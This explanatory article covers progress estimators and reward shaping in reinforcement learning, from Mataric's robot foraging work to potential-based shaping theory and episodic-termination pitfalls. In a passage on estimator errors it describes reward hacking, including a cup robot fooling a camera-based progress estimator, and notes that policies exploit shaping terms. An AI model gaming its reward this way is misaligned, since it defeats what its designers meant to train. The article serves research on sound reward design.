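# Progress estimators as reward signals in reinforcement learning: how they speed up learning and what happens when they are wrong

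## What is a progress estimator, and what does it replace?

In reinforcement learning, a progress estimator is a function that estimates how far along a task is. A programmer can write one by hand, for instance by measuring the distance still to travel, or a neural network can learn one from videos of people or robots doing the task. The estimator's output is used as reward, the number whose total the learning system is trained to maximize. The system then gets feedback at every step instead of only at the end of the task.

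The term "progress estimator" comes from robotics. In *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning*, Mataric (1994) looked for rewards that would let robots learn faster. In *Learning in Multi-Robot Systems*, Mataric (1996) described progress estimators as functions that reward or punish a robot according to "immediate measurable progress relative to specific goals". Many researchers now work on progress estimation because large pretrained models can estimate how far along a robot is from camera images and a written instruction. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts 114 methods for evaluating robot behaviour into five families, one of which estimates how far along the task is.

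A learning system gets better at whatever its reward measures, so once the estimate is part of the reward, the system can learn to exploit the estimate's errors.

### Learning from reward

A household robot has to carry a cup from a table to the sink. Its four possible actions are moving one step forward, moving one step back, closing the gripper and opening the gripper. The table is four steps straight ahead of the starting point, and the sink is nine steps beyond the table in the same direction. The shortest solution takes 15 actions (four steps forward, close, nine steps forward, open).

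The *state* is the situation at a given moment, including where the robot stands, where the cup is, and whether the gripper holds it. In each state the learner, called the *agent*, picks an *action*, and the environment returns a new state and a reward. The *policy* is the agent's rule for picking actions. It starts out close to random, and learning changes it so that the agent earns more reward.

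More exactly, the agent tries to maximise its *return*. This is the sum of the rewards over an episode (one attempt at the task), with later rewards multiplied by powers of a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Discounting favors reaching a reward sooner. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), γ is 0.99 and the agent receives a final reward of 1. That reward is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 at the start if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it, and 0.84 if it needs 17. So a cup robot that takes one step back and has to make it up loses about 2% of its return. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so the robot would have no reason to head for the table.

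The *value function* gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. When the agent is at the sink with the cup, the value is close to 1 under a policy that reliably opens the gripper there, and close to 0 under one that turns round and drives off. The agent has to learn these values from rewards it has already received, so its estimates are useless early in training. A progress estimate usually comes from outside the agent, which can therefore use it from the first attempt.

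### Reward at the end of the task

The simplest reward for the cup robot is 1 when the cup is in the sink and 0 otherwise. This is an *end-of-task reward*, also called a sparse or outcome reward. The designer only has to recognise success, which is much easier than describing how to achieve it. The reward also lets the agent find its own way to do the task. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, cites "Move 37" by the Go program AlphaGo, which could emerge because the reward did not prescribe how to play.

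But an untrained robot almost never reaches this reward. If it picks among its four actions at random, it finds the 15-action sequence about once in a billion attempts (4¹⁵ is roughly 1.07 billion). Longer attempts improve the odds, since the robot can wander and still arrive. Until it has arrived once, though, every attempt earns zero, so the rewards give the policy no information about which actions are better.

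The agent also learns little from a single success. Suppose the robot delivers the cup after 200 actions, having dropped it twice on the way, and receives a reward of 1 after the last action. Closing the gripper at the table helped, and opening it halfway to the sink hurt, but both came before the same reward. Working out which earlier actions deserve the credit is called *credit assignment*. When the only reward comes at the end of the task, the agent has to compare many attempts, including some successful ones, to do this.

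Rewarding an agent only at the end of a task loses the information in its failed attempts. In an example from *ProCredit* (2026), a method for training software agents, an agent correctly reads a list, changes a time and disables an entry called "Gym", but fails to disable another called "Work". Its outcome reward is zero, the same as for an agent that did nothing. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that robots face the same problem, because a success signal at the end doesn't show whether their current behaviour is advancing the task, leaving it unchanged or undoing earlier progress.

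### Judging progress on the way

For the cup robot a progress estimator is easy to write down. Let n be the number of actions that the robot still needs in state s, and let

Φ(s) = 1 − n/15.

The estimate is 0 at the start, 5/15 once the gripper holds the cup, and 1 when the cup lies in the sink. If the robot drops the cup halfway, the estimate falls by 1/15 because the robot needs one more action to pick it up again. A function that assigns a number to each state in this way is a *potential function*, hence the letter Φ.

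*ProCredit* does much the same for software. Each task comes with executable checks, each testing a concrete fact about the environment, and progress is the fraction of checks that the current state passes. Reading a list doesn't change the score. A correct modification raises it if it satisfies another check, and a wrong one can lower it by breaking a check that already passed. In the example above, the agent's two correct changes therefore count as some progress, although its outcome reward is zero.

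Few tasks come with such checks, and physical tasks usually require inferring progress from camera images. Zhang and colleagues explain that this is harder than detecting success because success is normally a yes-or-no question about the final state, whereas estimating progress requires placing the present moment within a longer course of events. A single image may not be enough for that. For example, a picture of the cup robot between table and sink with an empty gripper could show a robot that has just dropped the cup or one that drove past the table without stopping.

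Mataric's own estimators were coarser than either of these examples. They registered whether there was progress and ignored how much, and each was active only under certain conditions. (An estimator for bringing a load home, for instance, has nothing to measure while the robot carries no load.) She gave them two general forms. The two-valued form is

R = m if the agent makes progress, n if it does not, with m > 0 and n < 0,

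and the three-valued form is

R = i if the agent makes progress, j if it regresses, 0 otherwise, with i > 0 and j < 0.

Under the two-valued form, a cup robot that stands still in the middle of its route gets the penalty n, the same as for driving backwards, so it has a reason to try something else. The three-valued form gives it 0 for standing still and penalizes only driving backwards. In both forms, a short step forward gets the same reward as a long one, and the designer has to choose the constants by hand. Mataric called these functions "partial internal critics" and used them in addition to the reward for achieving the goal.

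### Turning the estimate into reward

"In addition to" is a choice, and everyone who trains with a progress estimator has to make it. Write F for the payment that the agent gets for progress. The designer can let it *replace* the task's own reward,

r = F,

or *add* it with some weight β,

r = r_task + βF.

Replacing the task's reward with F is tempting when there is no automatic way to detect success. F is then the agent's only reward, so nothing else corrects the estimator's errors. Adding F to the end-of-task reward makes F a *shaping reward*, which guides the agent until it earns the task's own reward. That reward protects less against the estimator's errors as β, the weight on progress, increases, and with a large enough β, F can outweigh it.

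The designer also has to choose F. Three choices are common, where s is the current state and s′ is the next one. The table gives the amounts for the cup robot after nine of its 15 actions, when Φ(s) = 0.6, with γ = 0.99.

| Payment | F | Robot carries the cup one step nearer | Robot waits | Robot drops the cup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level | Φ(s′) | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.533 |
| Change | Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | 0.067 | 0 | −0.067 |
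| Discounted change | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | 0.060 | −0.006 | −0.072 |

A *level reward* gives the agent the estimate itself as its reward at each step. The agent still receives 0.533 when it drops the cup, and waiting gives it nine tenths of the reward for moving on. Because these rewards continue until the episode ends, the total depends heavily on how long the agent spends in states with high estimates.

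A *difference reward* is the change in the estimate from one step to the next, so it is zero when the agent waits and negative when the agent loses progress. When these rewards are summed over an episode without discounting, each intermediate estimate is added once and subtracted once, which leaves Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). A robot that delivers the cup therefore receives a total reward of exactly 1, whatever route it takes.

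The discounted change differs from the plain change only by a small deduction at every step, (1 − γ)Φ(s′), which is 1% of Φ(s′) when γ is 0.99. This deduction distinguishes *potential-based shaping*, which provably leaves the best policy unchanged when added to the task's reward.

All of these are in current use. According to Liang and colleagues, early robotic reward models scored how well an image matched a description of the task and in some cases used that score directly as the reward, which is a level reward. *TimeRewarder* (2025) learns from videos how far apart in time two frames are and rewards the agent for the resulting change in progress. *Not All Actions Contribute Equally* (2026) rewards the reduction in estimated remaining distance over a short run of actions, without discounting, and adds a bonus for success. *Event2Reward* (2026) adds the discounted change, with a weight β,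 to the environment's existing reward. Papers call all of these "progress reward", so readers have to check the formula to see what the agent was rewarded for.

Some models measure progress without Φ by comparing an image from before an action with one from after it and returning a signed number for the progress in between. Zhang and colleagues note that this suits reinforcement learning well, since an estimate of progress over a transition is already in the form of a reward. However, measuring progress on the whole task requires adding up many such estimates, and their errors can add up as well.

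### What can be wrong with an estimator

*Reward misspecification* is a gap between the reward an agent trains on and what its designers want. Murphy illustrates it with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, in which an agent rewarded for making paper clips turns the world into a paper clip factory because its user forgot to state any constraints. *Reward hacking* is raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. For example, a cup robot whose estimator uses a single camera might learn to hold the cup where it looks, from the camera's angle, as if it is in the sink.

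*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) treats a reward function as a ranking of all policies by expected return. The proxy used in training ranks them differently from the designers' true reward. Hacking is possible when a change in policy raises expected return under the proxy but lowers it under the true reward. Small numerical errors in the proxy do not harm the final result if they leave the ranking unchanged, but a small error in the wrong place can reverse it.

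An estimator that is good enough for sorting finished recordings can still be dangerous as a shaping reward. When an engineer uses it for sorting, occasional errors put a few recordings in the wrong pile. Liang and colleagues point out that selection needs only the right order among the candidates, whereas shaping exposes the estimator to a policy that optimises against it. Because training searches for behaviour that scores well, it can find states that the estimator scores too highly. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* makes the general point that every additional shaping term gives the policy something new to exploit.

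Progress estimators can go wrong in two ways. A *biased* estimator systematically scores some states too high or too low. If the cup robot's estimator gives 0.9 to every state in which the robot is near the sink, with or without the cup, it overrates arriving without the cup. Learned estimators show a less obvious bias. Liang and colleagues ran 27 evaluators on videos of real robots and found that the step-by-step scores tracked how far the execution had run more closely than they tracked the state of the task.

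An *inconsistent* estimator gives scores that contradict each other. Suppose a model that compares before and after images scores a move from A to B as +0.10 and the move back as −0.06. The robot is back where it started, but its scores add up to 0.04 of progress. Mataric's three-valued form can produce the same contradiction. With i = 1 and j = −1, one long step back followed by two short steps forward gives a total reward of +1, even if the robot ends where it started. The plain change in a fixed Φ cannot produce this contradiction, because it sums to zero around any closed loop, however biased Φ is.

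Calling an estimator "inconsistent" here means only that its estimates contradict each other. In statistics, the term means that an estimator fails to converge on the true value as the amount of data grows.

Mataric acknowledged that the progress estimates available to a robot are intermittent, internally biased, inconsistent and occasionally incorrect, but said they could still speed up learning significantly if designers used them appropriately.

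## Do progress estimates speed up learning, and why?

Mataric tested this claim on real robots that gathered pucks. Those with progress estimators learned more of the task in 15 minutes than those without, but the experiment changed more than the reward, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from rewarding progress. Later simulations and theory show that in small tasks a good progress estimate can make learning much faster, while final performance stays about the same.

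### The foraging experiment

The experiment used up to four wheeled robots. Each had a gripper, bump sensors, infrared sensors and a radio link that gave its position. They had to find pucks in a small arena and carry them to a home region.

The robots had four built-in behaviours: wandering, dispersing (moving away from other robots), heading home and resting. Reflexes handled grasping a puck, dropping it at home and avoiding obstacles. Each robot only had to learn which behaviour to use when. Four yes-or-no facts defined its condition: whether it had a puck, whether it was at home, whether another robot was near, and whether it was night by its internal clock. This gave 16 possible conditions and, with four behaviours for each, a table of 64 values, all starting at 50.

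Grasping a puck, dropping it at home and waking up at home (being there when the clock's night ended) each earned a direct positive reward. Dropping a puck or waking up anywhere else earned a direct negative reward.

Two progress estimators added feedback between these events. The homing estimator, R_H, was active while the robot carried a puck. It gave a reward for moving nearer to home, a penalty for moving farther away and nothing otherwise. The intruder-avoidance estimator, R_I, was active while another robot was close. It gave a reward if the distance between the two robots increased and a penalty if it did not.

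The robot also used the estimators to decide when to stop a behaviour. If a behaviour made no progress for a fixed time, the robot switched to one that it had not yet tried in that condition, or to the one with the highest value if it had tried them all.

Mataric compared three schemes, running 20 trials of 15 minutes for each. She worked out an optimal policy by hand and scored the robots by how much of it they had learned.

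| Reward | Learning rule | Share of the best policy learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delivering a puck | Q-learning | At most 1/3 |
| All events | Summing | At least 1/2 (about 60% on average) |
| All events and both progress estimators | Summing | At least 2/3 |

*Q-learning* is a standard algorithm that estimates the return from each action in each state. The summing rule is cruder. The value of behaviour b in condition c is the total reward that the robot has received so far for using b in c:

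A(c, b) = Σ R(c, t).

### How much of the gain came from the estimators?

The first scheme learned about a third of the policy, or roughly five of the 16 conditions, which is little better than the four that a robot ranking its behaviours at random would get right on average. But the first scheme differs from the third in its learning rule and event rewards as well as its estimators, so the gap between them is weak evidence about the effect of progress estimates.

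Comparing the second and third schemes is fairer because they use the same learning rule and event rewards. The difference between 60% and two thirds is about one condition in 16, but it could be larger because the two-thirds figure is a minimum.

Even here, the estimators changed more than the reward, because they also interrupted stalled behaviours. Under the second scheme nothing interrupted the robots, so they wandered for too long instead of heading home. A timer that ended stalled behaviours without giving any reward might have produced part of the same gain, but none of the three schemes tested this.

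The scoring also favoured the estimators somewhat. In all four conditions in which the robot has a puck and is away from home, the hand-derived policy is to head home, which is what R_H rewards. The homing estimator therefore came close to specifying the correct action for a quarter of the table. Using a designer's knowledge this way is legitimate, but it makes the result depend on how well the designer already understands the task.

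The strongest evidence for the estimators comes from comparing conditions within the third scheme. The robots quickly learned what to do while carrying a puck, when the homing estimator was active. They took longer to learn how to find pucks, which no estimator covered, and the values for those conditions swung back and forth at first. When three or four robots learned at once, they got in each other's way, which slowed learning under all three schemes, and the conditions without an estimator were affected most.

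In one robot's final table, the top-ranked behaviour matched the best policy in 15 of the 16 conditions. The exception was carrying a puck near another robot by day, where wandering scored 100 and heading home scored 95. In that condition, R_I rewards any movement that increases the distance to the other robot, so it may have inflated wandering's score.

### Mataric's explanation, and her claim about noise

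Mataric gave three reasons why progress estimators help in a noisy world. They make the learner less sensitive to occasional errors. If a faulty sensor reading triggers a penalty while a robot is heading home, the steady reward for approaching home outweighs it. They also encourage exploration, since the robot drops behaviours that are getting nowhere. (This benefit comes from the interruptions and doesn't need any reward.)

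Her third reason is that progress estimators reduce the effect of lucky rewards. A robot carrying a puck may wander into the home region by accident, and the delivery reward then reinforces wandering. Without an estimator, the robot needs many more trials to learn that wandering usually fails. An estimator rewards it nearly every time it heads home, and over time these rewards outweigh the occasional lucky delivery.

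Mataric also reported that errors in the estimators did little harm. Radio delays often gave the robots wrong positions, so their progress estimates were often wrong too. They still learned quickly what to do with a puck, and the values for those conditions did not tend to oscillate. But all the robots had the same faulty radio system, and Mataric did not vary the amount of noise, so the experiment doesn't show how much noise they could have tolerated.

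We can expect learning to tolerate some random errors because they tend to average out. Suppose an estimator gives a reward of +1 or −1 and gets the direction right 70% of the time. The average reward for heading home is then 0.4 per reading. After 100 readings the total is around 40, with a standard deviation of about 9 if the errors are independent, so the right behaviour is very likely to stand out. A systematic error doesn't average out. If the radio put the home region in the wrong place, further readings would only make the robot more confident in the wrong direction.

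### A comparison with one learning rule

In *Reward and Diversity in Multirobot Foraging*, Balch removed one of these problems by using Q-learning throughout. In his version, teams of one to eight simulated robots collected red and blue objects and took each to the bin of the same colour. The robots chose among six behaviours, using nine yes-or-no facts about their surroundings.

Balch compared three reward schemes. The first rewarded a robot when it delivered an object. The second rewarded the whole team when any robot delivered one. The third followed Mataric's scheme, with rewards for picking up and delivering objects, a penalty for dropping them in the wrong place, and a progress reward for moving towards the right bin while holding an object. He left out the estimator for avoiding other robots because the robots' behaviours already avoided them.

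The robots with the third reward settled on a stable policy fastest, but by the end of training they collected about as many objects as the robots rewarded only for their own deliveries. Both did as well as Balch's best hand-programmed team. Teams with the shared reward did worse.

The progress-based scheme saved time, but the robots could learn the task without it. In Mataric's experiment, robots using Q-learning with a delivery reward had learned at most a third of the policy after 15 minutes. Balch's simulated robots had hundreds of trials, which was enough to learn the task from a delivery reward alone.

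Balch's comparison still doesn't isolate the progress estimator, since the third reward also rewarded picking up objects. He also measured speed by how often the robots' policies changed from one trial to the next, which shows when a policy becomes stable but not when it becomes good. He concluded that designers should normally reward performance directly, because this builds in fewer of their own assumptions, and use shaped rewards when learning has to be quick. The robots with shaped rewards also ended up most alike, which he thought was because they received more uniform guidance.

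### Why early feedback saves so much time

Suppose a lock has two buttons and opens after ten correct presses in a row. Any mistake sends it back to the start, and the correct sequence never changes.

Let E_k be the average number of random presses needed to get k correct presses in a row. The player first needs k − 1 in a row, which takes E_(k−1) presses, and then makes one more. Half the time that press is wrong and everything starts again. So

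E_k = E_(k−1) + 1 + ½E_k, which gives E_k = 2E_(k−1) + 2.

Since E_1 = 2, random play takes E_10 = 2,046 presses on average.

Now suppose that the player learns at once whether each press was right, and remembers it. In the worst case, its first guess is wrong at every position. Finding the mistake at position k takes k presses, because the player has to repeat the k − 1 correct ones first. Finding all ten mistakes takes 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 presses, and the final run takes another 10, so the player needs at most 65. With 20 positions, the worst case is 230 presses, while random play takes about 2.1 million.

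A difference reward provides this feedback. If Φ is the number of correct presses so far divided by ten, a correct press always earns a reward of 0.1 and a wrong one earns zero or less. The player can judge each press separately, without first getting the whole sequence right by chance.

A learner with only an end-of-task reward still has difficulty after it first opens the lock. One-step Q-learning credits the last press first. It can credit the ninth press only when the learner gets that far again and reaches a state that now has a value. Credit moves back to the start in this way, one press at a time. Grześ and Kudenko say researchers turned to reward shaping because this process is so slow.

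Random play is a weak baseline, however. A learner that can see how far the lock has advanced could note which presses sent it back and work out the sequence without a progress reward. When the agent can already see its progress, the reward adds no new information about the state, but it makes an ordinary learning algorithm prefer actions that make progress.

### The reward horizon

Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a measure called the *reward horizon*, which is the number of steps an agent has to look ahead to choose a good action from the rewards it sees. More exactly, a task has reward horizon H if an action that is close to the best over the next H steps is also close to the best over the whole task. This must hold in every state that some near-optimal policy would visit.

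With only an end-of-task reward, the cup robot needs a horizon of 15 steps at the start, because with any shorter horizon every plan gets zero reward. If the robot also gets the change in Φ as reward, one step is enough, because moving forward gives more reward than the other actions.

Laud proved that a short horizon speeds up learning for a simple algorithm. The algorithm tries every policy of H steps from a state, picks the best, marks the state as known and moves on to the next one. With four actions and no randomness, there are 4^H sequences to try, which is about a billion for H = 15, 1,024 for H = 5 and four for H = 1. The time needed depends on the number of states within the horizon along good routes, not on the size of the rest of the state space.

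These figures are upper limits for an algorithm that shares nothing between states, so a long horizon would slow a better algorithm less. The growth also need not be exponential. In a grid where the agent moves in four directions, only 2H² + 2H + 1 states lie within H moves, or 481 for H = 15. Laud also tested the theory on a grid world and a two-legged walking task, and reports that a shorter horizon led to faster learning in both.

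A horizon of one is the shortest possible. Laud showed that the agent always gets it if the shaping reward is what he calls *opportunity value*, the value of being in the next state minus the value of staying in the current one. To see why this works, write V*(s) for the optimal value function, the return from s under the best policy, and use it as the potential. The agent's total reward for a step is then

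r + γV*(s′) − V*(s).

If the task has no randomness, this reward is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. The cup robot with γ = 0.99 would get 0 for a step forward with the cup and about −0.019 for a step back, so it could choose correctly by looking only at the next reward. In a task with randomness, the same holds on average.

A designer who knew V* would already know how to do the task. In practice, a progress estimate is most useful when it is close to V*. An estimate can rank states well and still be far from V*, and that gap affects how fast the agent learns.

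### Progress estimates as starting values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed what potential-based shaping does inside a learning algorithm. Q-learning stores a number Q(s, a) for each action in each state. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, it updates that number by

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

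where α is the learning rate and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracket is the error in the old estimate.

Take two learners. One starts with the values Q₀(s, a) and receives the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) at every step. The other receives no shaping reward but starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). Suppose that both have so far changed their starting values by the same amounts, Δ(s, a). The first learner's error is

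r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max[Q₀(s′, a′) + Δ(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Δ(s, a).

The second learner's error is

r + γ max[Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′) + Δ(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − Δ(s, a).

Since Φ(s′) is the same for every action in s′, it can be moved outside the maximum, which makes the two errors equal. Both learners begin with Δ = 0, so the same experiences always lead to the same changes. Their Q-values still differ by Φ(s), but this difference is the same for all actions in a state, so it doesn't affect which action looks best, and the usual rules for choosing actions work the same way for both learners.

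Potential-based shaping therefore amounts to giving the learner an initial guess at the values. A good guess leaves much less to learn, and the learner gradually corrects a bad one through experience. This fits with the theorem that such shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, and it explains why the benefit comes early in training.

The result also shows that the guess can't help the learner choose an action on its first visit to a state, because the guess is the same for every action there. When the cup robot is halfway between the table and the sink, all four actions might start with a value of 0.6. After the robot has tried each once (with α = 1), moving forward has a value of 0.66 and dropping the cup 0.53. The robot still has to try the actions, but one try of each is enough to tell good from bad.

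Wiewiora concluded that a designer with a table of states might as well set the starting values instead of changing the rewards. He left continuous states, where there is no such table, for later work.

### Tests in grid worlds

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes the grid worlds in which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell tested potential-based shaping in 1999. An agent starts in one corner of a square grid and has to reach the opposite corner. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. Each step gives a reward of −1, and rewards are not discounted.

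An agent that heads for the goal makes about 0.8 squares of progress per step, so a reasonable guess at the optimal value is

Φ₀(s) = −(distance to the goal)/0.8.

At a distance of 18 squares, the potential Φ₀ is −22.5. Ng and his colleagues compared learners that used Φ₀ and 0.5Φ₀ with one that had no shaping. The learner with Φ₀ did best early on, but 0.5Φ₀ also helped.

Wiewiora's result explains why shaping with 0.5Φ₀ is better than no shaping. If Q-values start at zero, a learner without shaping initially assumes that it can reach the goal from anywhere without penalty, and it has to visit squares all over the grid to correct this. With Φ₀ the starting values are roughly right, and with 0.5Φ₀ they are about half as wrong as without shaping.

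In a second task, the agent had to pick up four flags in order before going to the goal. The simpler of two potentials was

Φ₀(s) = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5,

where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the steps to the goal. This potential changes only when the agent picks up a flag, so between flags it gives no guidance at all. It still sped up learning, and a more finely tuned potential worked better.

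An agent can learn a progress estimator from easier versions of its task, so designers don't have to write one. In *Autonomous Shaping* (Konidaris and Barto, 2005), an agent had to steer a rod past obstacles until its tip touched a target. Five beacons gave off signals that faded with distance, and in the first experiment one of them always sat on the target. After practising in a small world, the agent learned to predict a state's value from the five signals. It then used the predictions as starting values in a much larger world that it had never seen.

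Training in just one practice world significantly reduced the number of steps to the first success. In a second experiment, three beacons surrounded the target and none sat on it. This made the relation between signals and value harder to learn, but the agent found the target faster than in the first experiment, so the richer signal seems to have mattered more than an exact prediction. *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Shared Features* (Konidaris, Scheidwasser and Barto, 2012) later developed this into a general framework for transferring a learned shaping function from one task to related ones.

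All of these environments are small. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* criticizes the field for this, noting that most studies of whether potential-based shaping speeds up learning used grid worlds or other systems with few dimensions.

### What rewards for subgoals save

Many progress estimates move in jumps, like the count of flags. Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2022), in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, worked out how much computation such rewards save. They studied *value iteration*, which starts with a value of zero everywhere and repeatedly recomputes every state's value from its neighbours:

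V(s) ← max over actions of [r + γV(s′)].

When the only reward is at the goal, the first round gives a value to the states next to the goal, the second round to the states two steps away, and so on. A start state n steps from the goal gets a value only after n rounds, and until then an agent there has no values to guide its choice of action.

If every route has to pass the same subgoals in a fixed order, and the agent can reach each one only once per attempt, rewarding the subgoals lets values spread from all of them at the same time. The number of rounds the agent needs to find its way then equals the longest gap between consecutive subgoals. In one example, a grid of 16 squares, this takes three rounds instead of eight. If the cup robot earned a single reward for its first grasp of the cup, it would need 10 rounds instead of 15, because the longest remaining stretch is from the table to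 the sink. Evenly spaced subgoals would help more.

In value iteration, the agent already knows the effects of all its actions, so these figures measure computation, not attempts at the task. But Zhai and colleagues also found faster learning with Q-learning and several deep reinforcement learning methods, which learn from attempts. The effect can be large, as in their Pacman experiment. The agent wins by eating all the food before a ghost catches it, and its reward is 10 for winning and −10 for losing. The table gives the share of games it won after different amounts of Q-learning.

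| Extra reward | 500 episodes | 1,000 episodes | 1,500 episodes | 2,500 episodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.1% | 0.6% | 89.5% | 96.0% |
| 1 per food pellet | 33.0% | 78.0% | 92.6% | 98.4% |
| 10 per food pellet | 57.8% | 93.6% | 95.7% | 97.9% |
| 1 per food pellet and 1 per action survived | 1.9% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 12.9% |

Rewarding the agent for each pellet it eats is a difference reward, with the number of pellets eaten as the progress estimate. After 1,000 episodes, the agent wins most games with this reward and almost none without it. After 2,500 episodes, the difference has nearly disappeared, as it did with Balch's robots.

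Subgoals can also lead the agent away from the shortest route. When several routes to the goal pass different subgoals, the agent tends to go to the nearest subgoal first, whether or not it is on the shortest route. Zhai and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, in which the agent finds a route to the goal with much less computation but may not find the shortest one. In one of their examples, the agent reaches the goal by a detour after one or two rounds, then switches to the shortest route after further rounds if the reward sizes meet certain conditions.

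### When a poor estimate slows learning

More feedback does not always help, as the last row of the Pacman table shows. The agent was rewarded for staying alive, which is necessary for winning, but the reward measured time survived rather than progress. The agent focused on dodging the ghost, left food uneaten and eventually got caught. Mataric believed that her methods would accelerate learning "in any domain", which is true only if the estimator measures something that leads to the goal.

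An estimate can also measure the right thing on the wrong scale. Wiewiora points out that starting values strongly affect how long an agent takes to find a goal for the first time. If they are below the true values, the search time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions, but if they are high enough and the task has no randomness, it grows only polynomially. With high starting values, each action the learner tries turns out worse than its starting value predicted, so the learner moves on to something new, whereas with low ones, the first action it tries looks better than the rest, so the learner repeats it.

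This can happen with an estimator that ranks every state correctly. If Φ(s) = −(distance to the goal), γ = 0.99 and the agent is 100 steps away, the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is 1.99 for a step towards the goal, 1.00 for standing still and 0.01 for a step away. All three are positive, so if Q-values start at zero and the agent happens to step away first, that action looks better than the ones it hasn't tried. An agent that always picks the highest value will keep moving away from the goal, and only random exploration can correct it. Adding a constant of 200 to Φ doesn't change the ranking of states, but it lowers each shaping reward by 2. All three are then negative, so the agent tries the other actions.

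Estimates that are too high cause a different delay, because the agent has to find out that they are wrong. For example, the biased estimator gives 0.9 to every state near the sink, whether or not the agent has the cup. An agent that arrives without the cup finds no reward, but the neighbouring states are also valued at 0.9. With γ = 0.99 and α = 1, trying every action once in each of these states may lower their values by only 1%. It can take 59 such rounds for the values to fall below 0.5, and more with a smaller learning rate.

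Konidaris and Barto saw a mild form of this. Their trained agents found the target sooner, but then had to "unlearn" some overly optimistic estimates and took slightly longer to settle on a good route than an agent that started with low values everywhere. Low values worked well there because the task had no randomness, so once the agent found a route it gained little from exploring further. Konidaris and Barto also warn that an unlucky choice of practice tasks could leave an agent worse off than one with no training.

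## Which progress rewards leave the goal unchanged?

Konidaris and Barto's agents could unlearn their overly optimistic estimates because those estimates only set the starting values. A progress reward that continues throughout training can do more lasting damage because it can change which policy earns the most reward. Whether this happens depends mainly on the formula that turns the estimate into reward, and little on whether the estimate is right.

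### The policy-invariance theorem

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a designer can add a reward of the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to any task without changing which policies are best. Φ can be any potential function that is zero where the task ends.

The proof, as Klassen sets it out, takes a few lines. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting in the best possible way afterwards. It satisfies the *Bellman equation*,

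Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q*(s′, a′)],

where E is the average over possible next states and the maximum is over the next action a′. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action that can follow it.

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r − Φ(s) + γ max Q*(s′, a′)].

Then add γΦ(s′) on the right and take it away again. Since Φ(s′) is the same for every next action, the subtraction can go inside the maximum:

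Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max(Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

Writing Q̂(s, a) for Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) turns this into

Q̂(s, a) = E[r + F + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)].

This is the Bellman equation for the task with the shaping reward. When γ is below 1, it has only one solution, so Q̂ gives the optimal values of the shaped task. These differ from the original values by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in state s, so the same actions are best in both tasks.

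Klassen adds that shaping lowers the return from s by Φ(s) for every policy. A policy whose return is 0.02 below the best policy's without shaping is therefore still 0.02 below it with shaping.

The agent receives γΦ(s′) when it arrives in s′ and loses Φ(s′) when it leaves one step later. Discounting makes the two amounts equal, so they cancel. Over the whole run only −Φ(start) remains, which leaves the best policy unchanged. This holds even if Φ has nothing to do with progress. Its values could be random numbers, as long as the program used the same number on arrival and on departure.

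### A potential that points the wrong way

Suppose a programmer gets the sign wrong and gives the cup robot the potential Φ(s) = n/15, where n is the number of actions it still needs to finish. The estimate is now highest when the most actions remain and zero when the cup is in the sink.

At the start, with γ = 0.99, a step forward earns 0.99 × 14/15 − 1 = −0.076 and a step back earns 0.99 × 16/15 − 1 = 0.056. But if the robot steps back and then stands still, it loses 0.0107 at every later step, for a discounted total of 1.056. Its discounted shaping rewards therefore add up to 0.056 − 1.056 = −1.

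If the robot delivers the cup instead, its shaping rewards also add up to −1, but it receives the delivery reward as well. Shaping therefore doesn't change how much better it is to deliver the cup. The robot may take much longer to learn this, though, because all the early feedback favors the wrong actions.

### What happens when an episode ends

The payments cancel only if the agent leaves every state that it enters. When an episode stops, the agent has received the last state's potential and never gives it back. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what this does to the return G of an episode with N steps:

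shaped return = G + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The agent can't influence Φ(s₀), but its actions determine where and when the episode stops, so the leftover γᴺΦ(s_N) can change the best policy.

In Grześ's example, an agent chooses between two final states. The first has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of zero at the start, the agent gets 990 for reaching the first state and 109.9 for reaching the second. It prefers the first state, which has the lower task reward, whenever γ is above 10/99 (about 0.1).

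The solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops. For example, when the cup robot puts the cup in the sink, it should get 1 + 0 − 14/15 = 0.067 for that step, not 1 + 0.99 − 14/15 = 1.057. Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the last step, but that doesn't solve the problem, because the leftover then depends on the state just before the end.

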